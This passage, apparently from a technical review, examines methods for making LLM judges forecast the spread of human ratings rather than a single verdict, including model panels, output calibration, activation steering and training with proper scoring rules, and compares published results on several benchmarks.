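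The researchers project that no number of similar models would match one person on the two subjective qualities. That projection is shaky because it assumes that the benefit of each added model shrinks by a constant factor. The usual formula for averaging correlated ratings implies a slower decline. When fitted to the results for one and five models, it gives limits of about 0.46 and 0.48, slightly above the value for one person. Still, by either method, a very large panel would track these ratings only about as well as one person does. The study compares ratings across answers, so it doesn't show whether the spread of the models' ratings matches the spread among people.

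### Finding divisive items without knowing the shares

There is better evidence that panels can be used to identify texts that divide people. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among their 13 models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. This measure is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On tasks where the three human coders were fairly consistent, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the coders agreed and 0.250 on texts where they split. On the less consistent tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

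Unclear instructions seem to be one common cause. When the researchers rewrote the codebook for one task, agreement among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and most of the recent models also agreed better with the coders. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), which used 825 utterances labeled by experts, the majority vote of three models was less accurate when the models disagreed. In the same project, answers varied much more between models from different companies than between one model's imitations of different experts.

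But three coders are too few to establish what share of coders would give each answer. If 85% would answer yes, three coders will still split 38% of the time. So the political science study doesn't show whether a panel that divides 11 to 2 matches the human percentages.

Kohli could check the percentages against 100 human votes per item. On MNLI, the panel's average total variation distance from those votes rose from 0.19 on the third of items with the least human disagreement to 0.26 on the middle third and 0.35 on the most divisive third. Some increase is expected because small groups of people are also less precise on divisive items, but nine random raters would be off by only about 0.18 on average if people divide 45/35/20.

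Kohli's panel was also poor at ranking items by disagreement. The correlation between its entropy and the human entropy was 0.30, while the votes of just three people reached 0.44 in Kohli's other ChaosNLI study. The political science result may be better because telling clear texts from contested ones is easier than ranking contested ones. The political science texts were a random sample with many clear cases, whereas the ChaosNLI sentence pairs had already divided earlier annotators.

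A simple example shows how a panel can find divisive items but get the shares wrong. Suppose each model estimates what share of people prefer B, and votes for B if its estimate is above 50%. The estimates are right on average but vary between models, with a standard deviation of 10 points. In the last column, all the models also overestimate B's share by 10 points, perhaps because they are biased toward long answers.

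| People who prefer B | Models that vote for B | Models that vote for B with a shared lean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 84% |
| 60% | 84% | 98% |
| 70% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Without the shared lean, the models disagree most on the items that divide people most, so their disagreement ranks the items correctly. But the panel predicts 84% for the carpet pair instead of 60%, and a larger panel would not fix this. With the lean, the panel is nearly unanimous on the carpet pair and in fairly strong agreement on an item that divides people evenly.

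In this example, voting discards information that the models have. If each model stated its estimate as a percentage, the panel's average for the carpet pair would be 60% without the lean and 70% with it. The 32-model and nine-model studies did not test this, because they asked each model for its own label. A panel of stated percentages might do better than their pooled labels did. Its average would still include any error that all the models share, which a developer can detect only by comparing the panel with human ratings.

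## Can a fixed judge's output be corrected with human ratings?

Human ratings can help correct a fixed judge's errors. A developer collects human votes on a few hundred items and fits a rule that moves the judge's forecasts closer to those votes. The developer then applies the rule to the judge's forecasts for items that nobody has rated. Most of these methods work even on commercial models available only through an API, because the judge's parameters stay fixed.

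### One temperature for every item

Temperature scaling divides each of the judge's logits by the same number, T, before the softmax, so the probability of label k is proportional to e^(z_k/T). The developer searches for the T that minimizes error on the rated items, measured, for example, by the Brier score against the human shares. Suppose the developer has votes on the carpet pair and on two more pairs of answers, one about bicycle repair and one about a poem. The table gives the share for answer B.

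| Pair | People | Judge | Judge at T = 3.2 | Judge at T = 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 60% | 95% | 72% | 64% |
| Bicycle | 90% | 99% | 81% | 71% |
| Poem | 70% | 10% | 33% | 40% |

The judge gives "B" a 95% probability for the carpet pair, so its logit for "B" is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 higher than its logit for "A". Dividing this difference by a temperature of 3.2 gives 0.92, which the softmax turns into 72%. A temperature of 3.2 minimizes the total squared error in the share for B across the carpet and bicycle pairs, reducing it from 0.131 to 0.022. Neither forecast is exact, because matching the human votes would take a temperature of 7.3 for the carpet pair and 2.1 for the bicycle pair.

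The judge favors the wrong answer on the poem, as the models often did with emotion labels. No temperature can fix this, because a higher temperature moves B's share toward 50% but never past it. Including the poem in the fit also makes the correction worse for the other pairs. The best temperature rises to 5.2, which lowers the bicycle forecast to 71%, although 90% of people prefer B.

The best temperature also depends on the labels used to fit it. Using small BERT classifiers, *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to human vote shares on half of the ChaosNLI items. The temperatures fitted to vote shares were about 2.2 to 3.5 times as high and gave better forecasts on the other half of the items. For the smallest classifier on the MNLI pairs, they lowered the Brier score from 0.30 to 0.17. Fitting to majority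 labels favors high confidence in the winning label, so it leads to too little smoothing. Some of the difference may come from the items, though, because the majority labels came from a separate validation set, while the ChaosNLI items were chosen for being contested.

### Corrections that can change the winner

Judges can also misuse particular labels. Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, show this for translations rated from 0 to 6, where the judges mostly gave very high scores and people did not. Their remedy is a linear mapping from the judge's label to the human ones. If the judge gives label j, the forecast for label k is

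p_k = M_jk,

where M_jk is the average share of people who chose k on the rated items to which the judge gave j. Suppose the judge gave a 6 to forty rated translations, and on average 30% of people gave these a 6, 45% a 4 and 25% a 2. Every new translation that gets a 6 from the judge then gets a forecast of 30/45/25, with 4 as the most common rating. The method needs nothing but the judge's verdict. But if the judge picks B for both the carpet pair and the bicycle pair, both get the same forecast, so the mapping cannot tell a contested pair from a clear one.

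Dirichlet calibration uses the judge's whole distribution, q:

p = softmax(W ln q + b).

Here b is a list with one number per label, and each number makes its label more or less likely on every item. W is a table of weights with one row and one column per label, so the judge's probability for one label can affect the forecast for another. Temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero and W has 1/T on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 5 with 80% probability and a 4 with 20%, but tends to be too generous. Adding 1.39 to the score for 4 multiplies its odds by four, which changes the forecast to 50/50.

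With five labels, W and b contain 30 parameters, while temperature scaling has one. The usual version penalizes large off-diagonal weights in W and large values in b to avoid overfitting a small sample.

#### Separate corrections by entropy

A forecast of 99% may need a different correction from a forecast of 55%. NAPHA, which Steindl, Voskarides and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-judges to Human Judgment Distribution*, sorts items into three equal groups by the entropy of the judge's distribution. According to Lyu and colleagues, who re-implemented it, each group has its own small neural network that corrects the judge's distribution. Training minimizes the KL divergence from the human vote shares. Low-entropy and high-entropy forecasts can therefore get quite different corrections, but each network learns from only a third of the rated items.

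Lyu and colleagues found no benefit from the grouping in their tests. Across 14 benchmarks (described below), the three networks' mean JS distance from the human votes was 0.449, compared with 0.416 for a single network for all items. Giving the three networks the logarithms of the judge's probabilities reduced their distance to 0.396. An overconfident judge's probabilities are often so close to 0 or 1 that they look nearly identical, and logarithms spread them out.

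The original NAPHA method corrects percentages that the judge states, but Lyu and colleagues used token probabilities. Stated percentages usually start closer to the human votes, so these scores may not show how well NAPHA works on them.

### Bridge: adding features of the answers

All the corrections so far use only the judge's output, so two pairs with the same judge probabilities get the same forecast, even if answer B is much longer in one of them. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed Bridge, a statistical model that can also use measurable features of the answers.

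Bridge assumes that each item has a hidden score, H, for how much people like an answer, or prefer B to A. The probability that a person's rating falls below step k is

1 / (1 + e^(H − α_k)),

where the cutoffs α_k are the same for all items. The judge has its own score, J, which Bridge treats as a distorted version of the human one:

J = βH + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

The X's are features such as length or the amount of bold text, and each γ measures how much more the judge rewards that feature than people do. To fit the model, a developer first converts the judge's probabilities into J. With two labels, J is the logit for B minus the logit for A. An ordinal regression on the human ratings then estimates β, the γ's and the cutoffs. For a new item, the developer solves the equation for H.

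Suppose the judge favors neither answer, so J = 0, but B is one standard deviation longer than A. If β is 2 and the length coefficient γ is −1, then H = (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. With a cutoff of zero, the forecast for B is 62%, whereas temperature scaling would have left it at 50%.

#### Where judges and people differ

Maia Polo and colleagues applied Bridge to six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, on two datasets: BigGen Bench, which contains ratings of single answers, and Chatbot Arena, which contains users' choices between two answers. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features, Bridge improved accuracy, calibration and cross-entropy on average. It did as well as ordinary logistic regression on Chatbot Arena and better on BigGen Bench. Each Chatbot Arena comparison has only one user's choice, so the test shows that the forecasts improved overall but not how far any single forecast was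 from the split of human votes.

With features included, all six judges gave less weight to length than people did on both datasets, contrary to the common belief that judges favor long answers. Penalizing length could therefore move a judge further from human opinion. On Chatbot Arena, people also gave more weight than the judges to creative and engaging answers, and less to bold text.

The regression's length estimate applies to answers that are alike on the other features. Long answers often have more headings and lists, which several of the judges valued more than people did on BigGen Bench, so a judge could prefer long answers overall and still undervalue length itself. The estimates are correlations, and the differences were not statistically significant on technical questions alone, though that sample was smaller.

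### Changing the judge's activations

A judge may have information about an item that isn't reflected in its verdict. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, processes a prompt in 28 layers. Each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next, and the final layer's activations determine the logits. Lyu and colleagues' method, Human-Residual Steering, makes a small change to the activations at one layer and lets the remaining layers run as usual.

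The researchers began with an oracle test, which corrects the judge's forecast for each item using the human votes on that same item. They looked for the smallest change to one layer's activations that would make the judge's output match the votes. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, this reduced the JS distance from 0.565 to 0.179 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.490 to 0.184 for Llama-3.1-8B. Restricting the changes to combinations of eight fixed directions preserved 84% of the improvement for Qwen and 99% for Llama.

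The oracle test shows that a change at one layer can produce nearly the right output, but not that the judge already had information about how people would vote. The output is only three to six probabilities, and the activations contain far more numbers, so it is not surprising that a working change can be found when the answer is known. Predicting the change for an item that nobody has rated is harder.

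#### How the correction learns

For a new item, the method changes the activations h to

h′ = h + αVa.

V contains the directions, usually eight. The list a sets how far to move along each one, and α is an overall strength that the researchers chose using separate validation items. A linear formula calculates a from the item's activations and the judge's original logits. Training adjusts only V and this formula, which together have at most 115,000 numbers, compared with about 7 billion in the model.

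Training used proper scoring rules. For ordered ratings, the researchers scored each forecast against every individual rating with the ranked probability score and averaged the scores. For unordered labels, they used cross-entropy against slightly smoothed human vote shares. Using cross-entropy instead for the ordered ratings raised Qwen's mean JS distance on those 11 benchmarks from 0.370 to 0.389.

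The oracle test inspired the method but may not be needed to run it. The researchers normally started V from the directions they found in the oracle test, but random starting directions worked equally well on HelpSteer2.

#### Results on 14 benchmarks

The benchmarks come from eight sources. They include four qualities of summaries from SummEval, four qualities of chatbot replies from Topical-Chat, and ratings from FLASK, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The three sources with unordered labels are ChaosNLI, the sentiment dataset DynaSent, and Scruples, in which people judge who was in the wrong in a personal story. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's mean JS distance from the human votes, using natural logarithms, and the share of Human-Residual Steering's improvement that each method achieved.

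| Method | Mean JS distance | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.565 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 | 42% |
| NAPHA, using logarithms | 0.396 | 79% |
| Linear mapping | 0.393 | 81% |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 | 88% |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 | 100% |

With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, steering came closer to the human votes than every output correction on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. It also did better with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, though Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on only ten benchmarks. Across all four judges, steering beat the best output correction in 46 of 52 comparisons, even though the researchers chose that correction separately for each benchmark after seeing the test results. Changing the judge's parameters did slightly better than steering, with a mean of 0.338 for Qwen2.5-7B.

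Dirichlet calibration, which needs only the judge's probabilities, achieved 88% of the improvement. On the proper scores, it achieved 94%. In the run for which the researchers also report KL divergence, Dirichlet calibration beat steering on 8 of the 14 benchmarks. The linear mapping, which uses only the verdict, achieved 81% of the improvement. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning how raters usually use the scale, rather than from identifying which items divide them.

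About 85% of the human ratings in two of the SummEval benchmarks, consistency and fluency, are 5s, and the uncorrected judge rarely matched them. These two benchmarks account for 40% of Dirichlet calibration's total gain. Predicting the dataset average for every item would probably have done well on them too, but the comparison doesn't include that baseline.

The last 12% still matters. Ten of the benchmarks have only three raters per item, and even a perfect forecast for a 60/40 population would have an average JS distance of about 0.20 from three votes. Part of the remaining 0.352 is therefore noise that no method can remove, so a further reduction of 0.025 is a larger share of the removable error than of the total. On ChaosNLI, where 100 people rated each test item, temperature scaling reached 0.220, Dirichlet calibration 0.214 and steering 0.198.

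Steering also raised the rank correlation between the judge's average ratings and people's average ratings from 0.449 to 0.579. Some other methods predict only a single score for each item. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, correct a judge's score with a regression on the score and the judge's written explanation. Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *SAJA*, have the judge fill in a rubric and convert the answers into one score. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the better version of SAJA reached a correlation of 0.474, but it learned from at most 1,500 rated items, while steering used the full training set.

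Corrections can also make good forecasts worse. On the quarter of HelpSteer2 items where the original judge scored best, the trained methods worsened between 71% and 84% of the forecasts. We should expect some of this because, with three or four raters per item, some forecasts score well by luck, and almost any change to those will look harmful.

### Estimating an average from a few human ratings

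Developers often need only an average, such as how often people find a chatbot's answers helpful, rather than the split of votes on each item. Lyu and colleagues tested whether corrected forecasts could make such estimates more precise. In this method, the judge makes forecasts for all items, people rate a random tenth of the items, and comparing the two on the rated items gives an estimate of how far off the forecasts are.

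Suppose the judge predicts that people would find 70% of a thousand answers helpful. On the hundred answers that people also rate, the judge's average is 69% and theirs is 59%. The judge is about 10 points too high, so the estimate for the full thousand is 60%. In general,

estimate = (1/N) Σ [λf_i + (s_i/π)(h_i − λf_i)],

where f_i is the judge's forecast for item i, h_i is the human share, and s_i is 1 if people rated the item and 0 otherwise. The chance of being rated, π, is 0.1 here. The weight λ controls how much the forecasts count, and the example above uses λ = 1. For a fixed λ, random selection keeps the estimate correct on average even if the judge is biased. Better forecasts make it more precise, because they leave smaller errors to estimate from the rated items.

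The researchers simulated this thousands of times on HelpSteer2 and on code comparisons from HelpSteer3. They expressed the gain as the percentage of extra rated items needed to reach the same precision without a judge.

| Forecasts | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3, code |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | +2% | −40% |
| NAPHA | +16% | +9% |
| Dirichlet calibration | +21% | +26% |
| Human-Residual Steering | +38% | +39% |

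With steering, 100 rated items gave about as much precision as 138 or 139 without it. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Steering's lead over Dirichlet calibration is much larger in precision than in JS distance, presumably because the estimate depends on distinguishing well-liked answers from disliked ones as well as matching the raters' general habits.

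The gains do not account for the ratings needed to prepare the correction. On HelpSteer2, people rated about 280 items in each simulated evaluation, so a gain of 38% is equivalent to rating a little over 100 more items. The correction was trained on 14,190 items with more than three ratings each, and setting λ took another 1,900 or so. A developer who needs one estimate would do better to collect more ratings, but the correction is worthwhile for a team that repeatedly evaluates new versions of similar answers.

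### How many ratings does a correction need?

Temperature scaling fits only one number, so a small sample is enough. Van den Burg and colleagues fitted their linear mapping on 100 items. Lyu and colleagues reran Dirichlet calibration and steering on three of the benchmarks with smaller training sets. The scores below are ranked probability scores for FLASK and SummEval and Brier scores for DynaSent. Lower is better for both metrics.

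| Benchmark | Training items | No correction | Temperature | Dirichlet | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK | 100 | 0.960 | 0.758 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
| SummEval coherence | 100 | 1.095 | 0.720 | 0.611 | 0.576 |
| DynaSent | 100 | 0.728 | 0.536 | 0.501 | 0.505 |
| DynaSent | 1,000 | 0.728 | 0.527 | 0.491 | 0.482 |

On each benchmark, Dirichlet calibration with 100 items came within 0.011 of its score with all the data. Steering was better on one of the three, and on DynaSent it was better only with about a thousand items. The table also doesn't count the validation set, which steering used in full to decide when to stop training and how strongly to steer. For DynaSent, that adds 3,707 rated items. Dirichlet calibration used only the training items to choose its settings, so its figure of 100 is closer to what a developer would need.

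Steering also requires access to a model's activations, so it can't be used with most commercial judges. It needs a second pass through the later layers for every item as well. Dirichlet calibration is the sensible first choice for most developers.

The items used to fit the correction do not all need several raters. Under a proper scoring rule, a correction can learn vote shares from one vote per item, because its errors on individual votes average out over many items. With a budget of 300 votes, rating 300 items once will often produce a better correction than rating 100 items three times. Several votes per item matter more in the test set, where the developer measures how close each forecast is to the human vote split.

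### New tasks and new raters

A correction learned on one task helps much less on another. Lyu and colleagues trained corrections on each of seven benchmarks with five-point scales and applied them to the other six. Without correction, the mean ranked probability score was 1.096.

| Correction | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.489 | 0.732 |
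| Human-Residual Steering | 0.473 | 0.850 |

Dirichlet calibration kept 60% of its improvement on new benchmarks and steering only 39%, less than temperature scaling, which scored 0.825. The more detailed correction had apparently learned more that applied only to its own task. Some corrections transferred well, such as a steering correction trained on SummEval's fluency ratings, which scored 0.201 on consistency, compared with 0.199 for one trained on consistency itself. But raters gave mostly 5s on both qualities, so the correction may only have shifted predictions toward 5. Corrections trained on HelpSteer2 or Topical-Chat worsened the forecasts for several SummEval qualities.

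There is less evidence on whether corrections work for new groups of raters. On ChaosNLI, corrections trained on items with five earlier labels each worked well when tested on different items labeled by 100 new annotators. This suggests that a correction can carry over to new people doing the same task. But both groups labeled the same kind of English sentence pairs, so the result provides little evidence about raters with different tastes.

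Even a perfect correction can become wrong if the population of raters changes. In the earlier example, B's share on the carpet pair rose from 60% to 68% when most of the raters were beginners, and the judge's output would not show such a change. A developer who moves to a new task or audience therefore needs a fresh sample of ratings, at least to check the old correction. If the errors are all in the same direction, refitting the shifts in b may be enough, which takes fewer ratings than fitting a new correction.

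## Can a judge be trained to report the split?

Developers can also train the judge on human ratings, which changes its parameters instead of correcting its output afterwards. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, this did slightly better than steering a fixed judge. But training needs more computing and full access to the model, so it is worth doing only if it improves enough on correcting the output.

### Ten ratings on one item or one rating on ten

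A developer who can afford 50,000 ratings could have ten people rate each of 5,000 pairs of answers, or one person rate each of 50,000 pairs. With ten ratings, the training target for the carpet pair is a share of the votes, such as 60%, with a typical sampling error of 15 points. With one rating, the target is only "A" or "B", but the judge learns from ten times as many pairs.

One human vote per pair is enough to train a judge's token probabilities to match the split. If 60% of the votes on similar pairs are for B, the usual training loss is lowest when the judge gives "B" a probability of 60%.

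Single votes work badly if the judge learns to write a percentage by imitating examples. The examples would say "100%" after every vote for B and "0%" after every vote for A. If 60% of people prefer B, the judge would learn to write "100%" in 60% of runs, and at temperature 0 it would write "100%" every time. Imitation therefore needs several ratings per item. Reinforcement learning can use single votes because the judge writes its own percentage and receives a reward that depends on the vote.

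### Why one vote can teach a percentage

Let r be the share for B that the judge reports, and let y be 1 if the rater picks B and 0 if the rater picks A. The Brier reward is 1 − (r − y)². If a share p of the population prefers B, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The judge's report affects only the last term, which is zero when r = p. The judge therefore scores highest by reporting the population share, even though no single vote reveals that share. For the carpet pair, p is 0.6.

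| Report for B | Reward if the rater picks B | Reward if the rater picks A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

*Judging with Confidence* (Li et al.) proves this result and shows that a judge also loses reward when its report varies between runs. A judge that reports 40% half the time and 80% the other half is right on average but earns only 0.72. A reply without a readable percentage earns zero, so the judge also learns to follow the format.

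Training pushes the judge's reports up after a vote for B, because a higher report would have earned more, and down after a vote for A. At 60%, each downward push is one and a half times as strong as each upward push, but votes for B are one and a half times as common, so the pushes balance. They balance across all the pairs that look alike to the judge, so if it can't tell the carpet pair from pairs on which 90% of people prefer B, it will learn to report a figure between 60% and 90%.

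Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, ln(r) after a vote for B and ln(1 − r) after a vote for A. The best report is the same as under the Brier reward, but confident mistakes are penalized much more. A report of 1% before a vote for B receives a penalty of 4.6, compared with 0.98 under the Brier reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scoring rules as rewards and notes that, with finite training, they can teach a model different things because each emphasizes a different part of the probability range.

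### Training on vote shares

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to match their token probabilities to human vote shares. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), describes the method and results in detail. The loss is

α KL(h‖q) + (1 − α) CE(m, q),

where h is the human split, q is the judge's distribution, and CE is the cross-entropy with the majority label, m. The researchers added the second term to stabilize training, and found that an α of about 0.8 worked best.

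The majority-label term also changes what the judge learns to report. Minimizing the combined loss means matching a target that weights the human split at 80% and the majority label at 20%. For the carpet pair, that target is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100%, or 68%. A judge that learned this target perfectly would overestimate the majority's share on every divided item.

#### Allowing for small groups of raters

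Most of the splits came from only a few raters, so Chen and colleagues didn't train the judge on them exactly as observed. Before each update, their program searches near the observed split for the one the judge predicts worst, then trains the judge on it. If six of ten raters chose B and the judge forecasts 80%, the search moves the target from 60% further away from the forecast, toward 42% at the largest search radius they tried.

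The perturbation has a useful side effect on unanimous items, where it acts partly like label smoothing. If all the raters picked B, the target for B can fall as low as 82% at the largest radius, and the forecast that minimizes the worst-case KL divergence is about 93%. This smoothing makes sense for small groups of raters, which tend to look more unanimous than the population, but the same radius applies however many people rated the item.

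#### Results on four datasets

Two of the datasets, SNLI and MNLI, contain sentence pairs with five labels each. SummEval has ratings of summaries from 1 to 5. MT-Bench has comparisons of chatbot answers, where raters choose A, B or a tie. Chen and colleagues trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest. The table gives the KL divergence from the human votes.

| Judge | SNLI | MNLI | SummEval | MT-Bench |
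|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 1.75 | 1.16 | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| Qwen, untrained | 2.08 | 1.77 | 4.94 | 3.36 |
| Qwen, trained on majority labels | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Qwen, trained on vote shares | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama, untrained | 0.90 | 0.67 | 3.60 | 1.58 |
| Llama, trained on majority labels | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Llama, trained on vote shares | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

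Compared with training on majority labels, training on vote shares reduced the divergence by 57% to 69% on the sentence pairs and by 12% to 30% on the other two datasets. Accuracy on the majority label hardly changed. It fell by at most 0.2 points and rose by at most 2.2.

The untrained judges are a weak baseline. Assuming natural logarithms, predicting an even split can't score worse than 1.10 with three labels or 1.61 with five. Only Llama on SNLI and MNLI scored below those limits, so most of the untrained judges did worse than an even split would have. The majority-trained judges are a fairer comparison, but adjusting their temperature might have narrowed the gap, and Chen and colleagues did not do this.

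On MT-Bench, nearly all of Qwen's improvement over majority training came from the perturbation. Without it, training on vote shares scored 0.831, against 0.833 for majority labels. Some MT-Bench comparisons have only one human vote, so their vote share and majority label are the same. The improvement on MT-Bench could therefore come from lower confidence, without the judge getting any better at identifying which comparisons divide people.

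The perturbation also helped both models on MNLI and SummEval. In another test, the researchers added random noise to the human splits used for scoring. Their judge kept its lead, but its divergence on SummEval rose from 0.53 to 0.61, about as much as the majority-trained judge's did, so the test is little evidence that their judge is more robust.

### Training on single votes

Li and colleagues compared two ways of using 50,000 labels. They trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B to write a percentage, using either supervised training on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each or reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one label each. They tested the models on another 1,000 pairs with ten labels each.

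The table gives the mean squared error in the share for B. The last two columns show how much the judge's estimate for the same answer changed, on average, when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

| Method | Gemma, error | Qwen, error | Gemma, order effect | Qwen, order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.1255 | 0.1823 | 22 points | 35 points |
| Stated probability after reasoning | 0.1065 | 0.1571 | 17 points | 31 points |
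| Ten sampled verdicts | 0.1248 | 0.1916 | – | – |
| Thirty sampled verdicts | 0.1217 | 0.1840 | – | – |
| Token probabilities | 0.1162 | 0.1775 | 19 points | 34 points |
| Token probabilities, temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 0.1173 | 12 points | 20 points |
| Supervised training | 0.0972 | 0.1143 | 19 points | 18 points |
| Supervised training with reasoning | 0.1033 | 0.1033 | 23 points | 17 points |
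| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic reward | 0.0934 | 0.1192 | 12 points | 13 points |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.0764 | 0.0893 | 10 points | 10 points |

The Brier reward did best with both models. But for Gemma, temperature scaling alone, which fits only one number, beat every kind of training except the Brier reward. It also had the lowest calibration error, 0.083 against 0.088 for the Brier reward, which contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that their methods beat the baselines on every metric. Training helped Qwen more, perhaps because it started out much worse.

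Even the best Gemma judge was typically off by about 28 points, compared with 29 for temperature scaling. Little of this error is sampling noise, since ten votes add at most 0.025 to the squared error.

Some of the trained judges' advantage seems to come from picking the majority label more often. Brier training raised Gemma's agreement with that label from 81% to 87%, while temperature scaling can't change which label a judge ranks first. Li and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to the trained judges, so their results don't show how the two methods would work together.

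The untrained judges also had to answer a less suitable question. The prompt asked for the probability that answer B is better, and described 50% as meaning similar quality. A judge could reasonably answer 95% when people split 80/20 in favor of B. Training taught the judge to report a vote share, but asking an untrained judge what share of raters would pick B might have achieved part of the gain.

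#### Why did single votes do better?

Li and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than precise targets. Their main comparison can't establish this, because the two methods differ in both training data and training procedure. A follow-up with Qwen is more informative because it used the Brier reward for both datasets. Training on the 5,000 pairs with ten labels each improved the judge over the untrained model, but training on the 50,000 single votes improved it more, so the larger set of pairs helped.

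They attribute the logarithmic reward's weaker results to its heavy penalties, which could make training unstable. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The training procedure can also undermine a proper reward. Li and colleagues used GRPO, a method in which the judge writes several replies to each pair (here 32) and learns from how their rewards compare. Standard GRPO divides the differences in reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the 32 reports are close together, this makes the upward and downward pushes on the judge's report about equally strong. On pairs like the carpet pair, 60% of the pushes would be upward, and the report would drift toward 100%.

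Li and colleagues' examples show the overconfidence expected if they kept that step. On four test pairs with target shares of 100%, 90%, 70% and 50%, the Brier-trained judges predicted 99%, 98%, 99% and 75%. Four selected examples are weak evidence, but developers who use this reward should check that their version of GRPO doesn't cancel the reward's main advantage.

#### Order bias

Without training, Qwen's stated probabilities favored the same answer in both orders on only 50% of pairs. Brier training raised that figure to 90%, and raised Gemma's from 73% to 89%. The researchers describe the bias as nearly eliminated, but an average shift of 10 points could still turn a forecast of 55% into 45%.

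The improvement may come from how Li and colleagues expanded the training data rather than from learning vote shares. For every training pair, they added a copy with the answers swapped and the label flipped, which directly teaches the judge to ignore order. They did not test whether training on majority labels with the same copies would have helped as much.

#### The votes did not come from people

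The biggest limitation of this study is that all the votes in its training set and main test came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each vote, the researchers gave Gemini one of seven personas at random. They chose an everyday user 40% of the time. The other personas included a technical specialist, a safety advocate and a "concision champion" who penalizes unnecessary words. The errors in the table therefore measure how well a small judge predicts the votes of Gemini's simulated raters, and those votes may split quite differently from people's.

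The researchers tested their judges on human labels from PandaLM, which has three expert votes on each of about 1,000 comparisons. Brier-trained Gemma agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But they measured only agreement with the majority, and a judge can match the majority while badly misjudging the split. They also don't report a PandaLM score for untrained Gemma, so it's unclear how much the training helped.

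A second human test used 900 Chatbot Arena comparisons between two versions of Gemma. People preferred the older version 43% of the time. Li and colleagues found that the trained judges estimated this overall rate more accurately than the untrained ones, and the best estimate was off by 7 points. Errors on individual comparisons can cancel out in an overall rate, so this result doesn't show that the judge can predict how people divide on a single comparison.

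Training could also make a judge worse at questions with a correct answer. Brier-trained Gemma scored 47% on JudgeBench, which tests judges on such questions, compared with 51% for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues say training preserved performance on these tasks, but again report no score for the untrained model.

### How much does training add to a correction?

The cleanest comparison uses human votes, although it tests a small text classifier instead of a language model judge. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) used 9,553 abusive Instagram comments. Five annotators rated each comment as mild, moderate or severe bullying, and all five agreed on the severity of only 4% of the comments.

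The researchers trained one version of DeBERTa on majority labels and another on vote shares, keeping everything else the same, and then corrected the outputs of both. The table gives the Brier score against the human shares. Even a prediction that matched the population's shares exactly would score about 0.069, because five votes are a noisy sample.

| Classifier | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
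| With temperature scaling | 0.182 |
| With a correction fitted to vote shares | 0.144 |
| Trained on vote shares, no correction | 0.155 |
| Trained on vote shares, with the same correction | 0.137 |

Temperature scaling removed half of the avoidable error without using any vote shares. A Dirichlet correction with 12 parameters brought the total to 67%, and training on vote shares raised it to 70%. The corrected majority-trained classifier beat the uncorrected share-trained one. Training on shares gave a small but consistent gain, including when Bisharat and colleagues scored the forecasts against a vote they had withheld from training.

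On two other datasets, one about irony and one about abuse of chatbots, temperature scaling removed 63% and 27% of the avoidable error. The Dirichlet correction did no better on either, while training on shares removed 67% and 32%. Developers should therefore try temperature scaling, the simplest correction, first and include it in any test of a trained judge. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) also reports that models predict distributions better when trained on shares than on single labels, in a task about the unstated link between two pieces of text.

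Fitting the correction to one vote per comment again worked as well as fitting it to all five, with a Brier score of 0.146 in both cases. This result, from real human votes, supports the idea behind Li and colleagues' reward, at least for a correction with few parameters.

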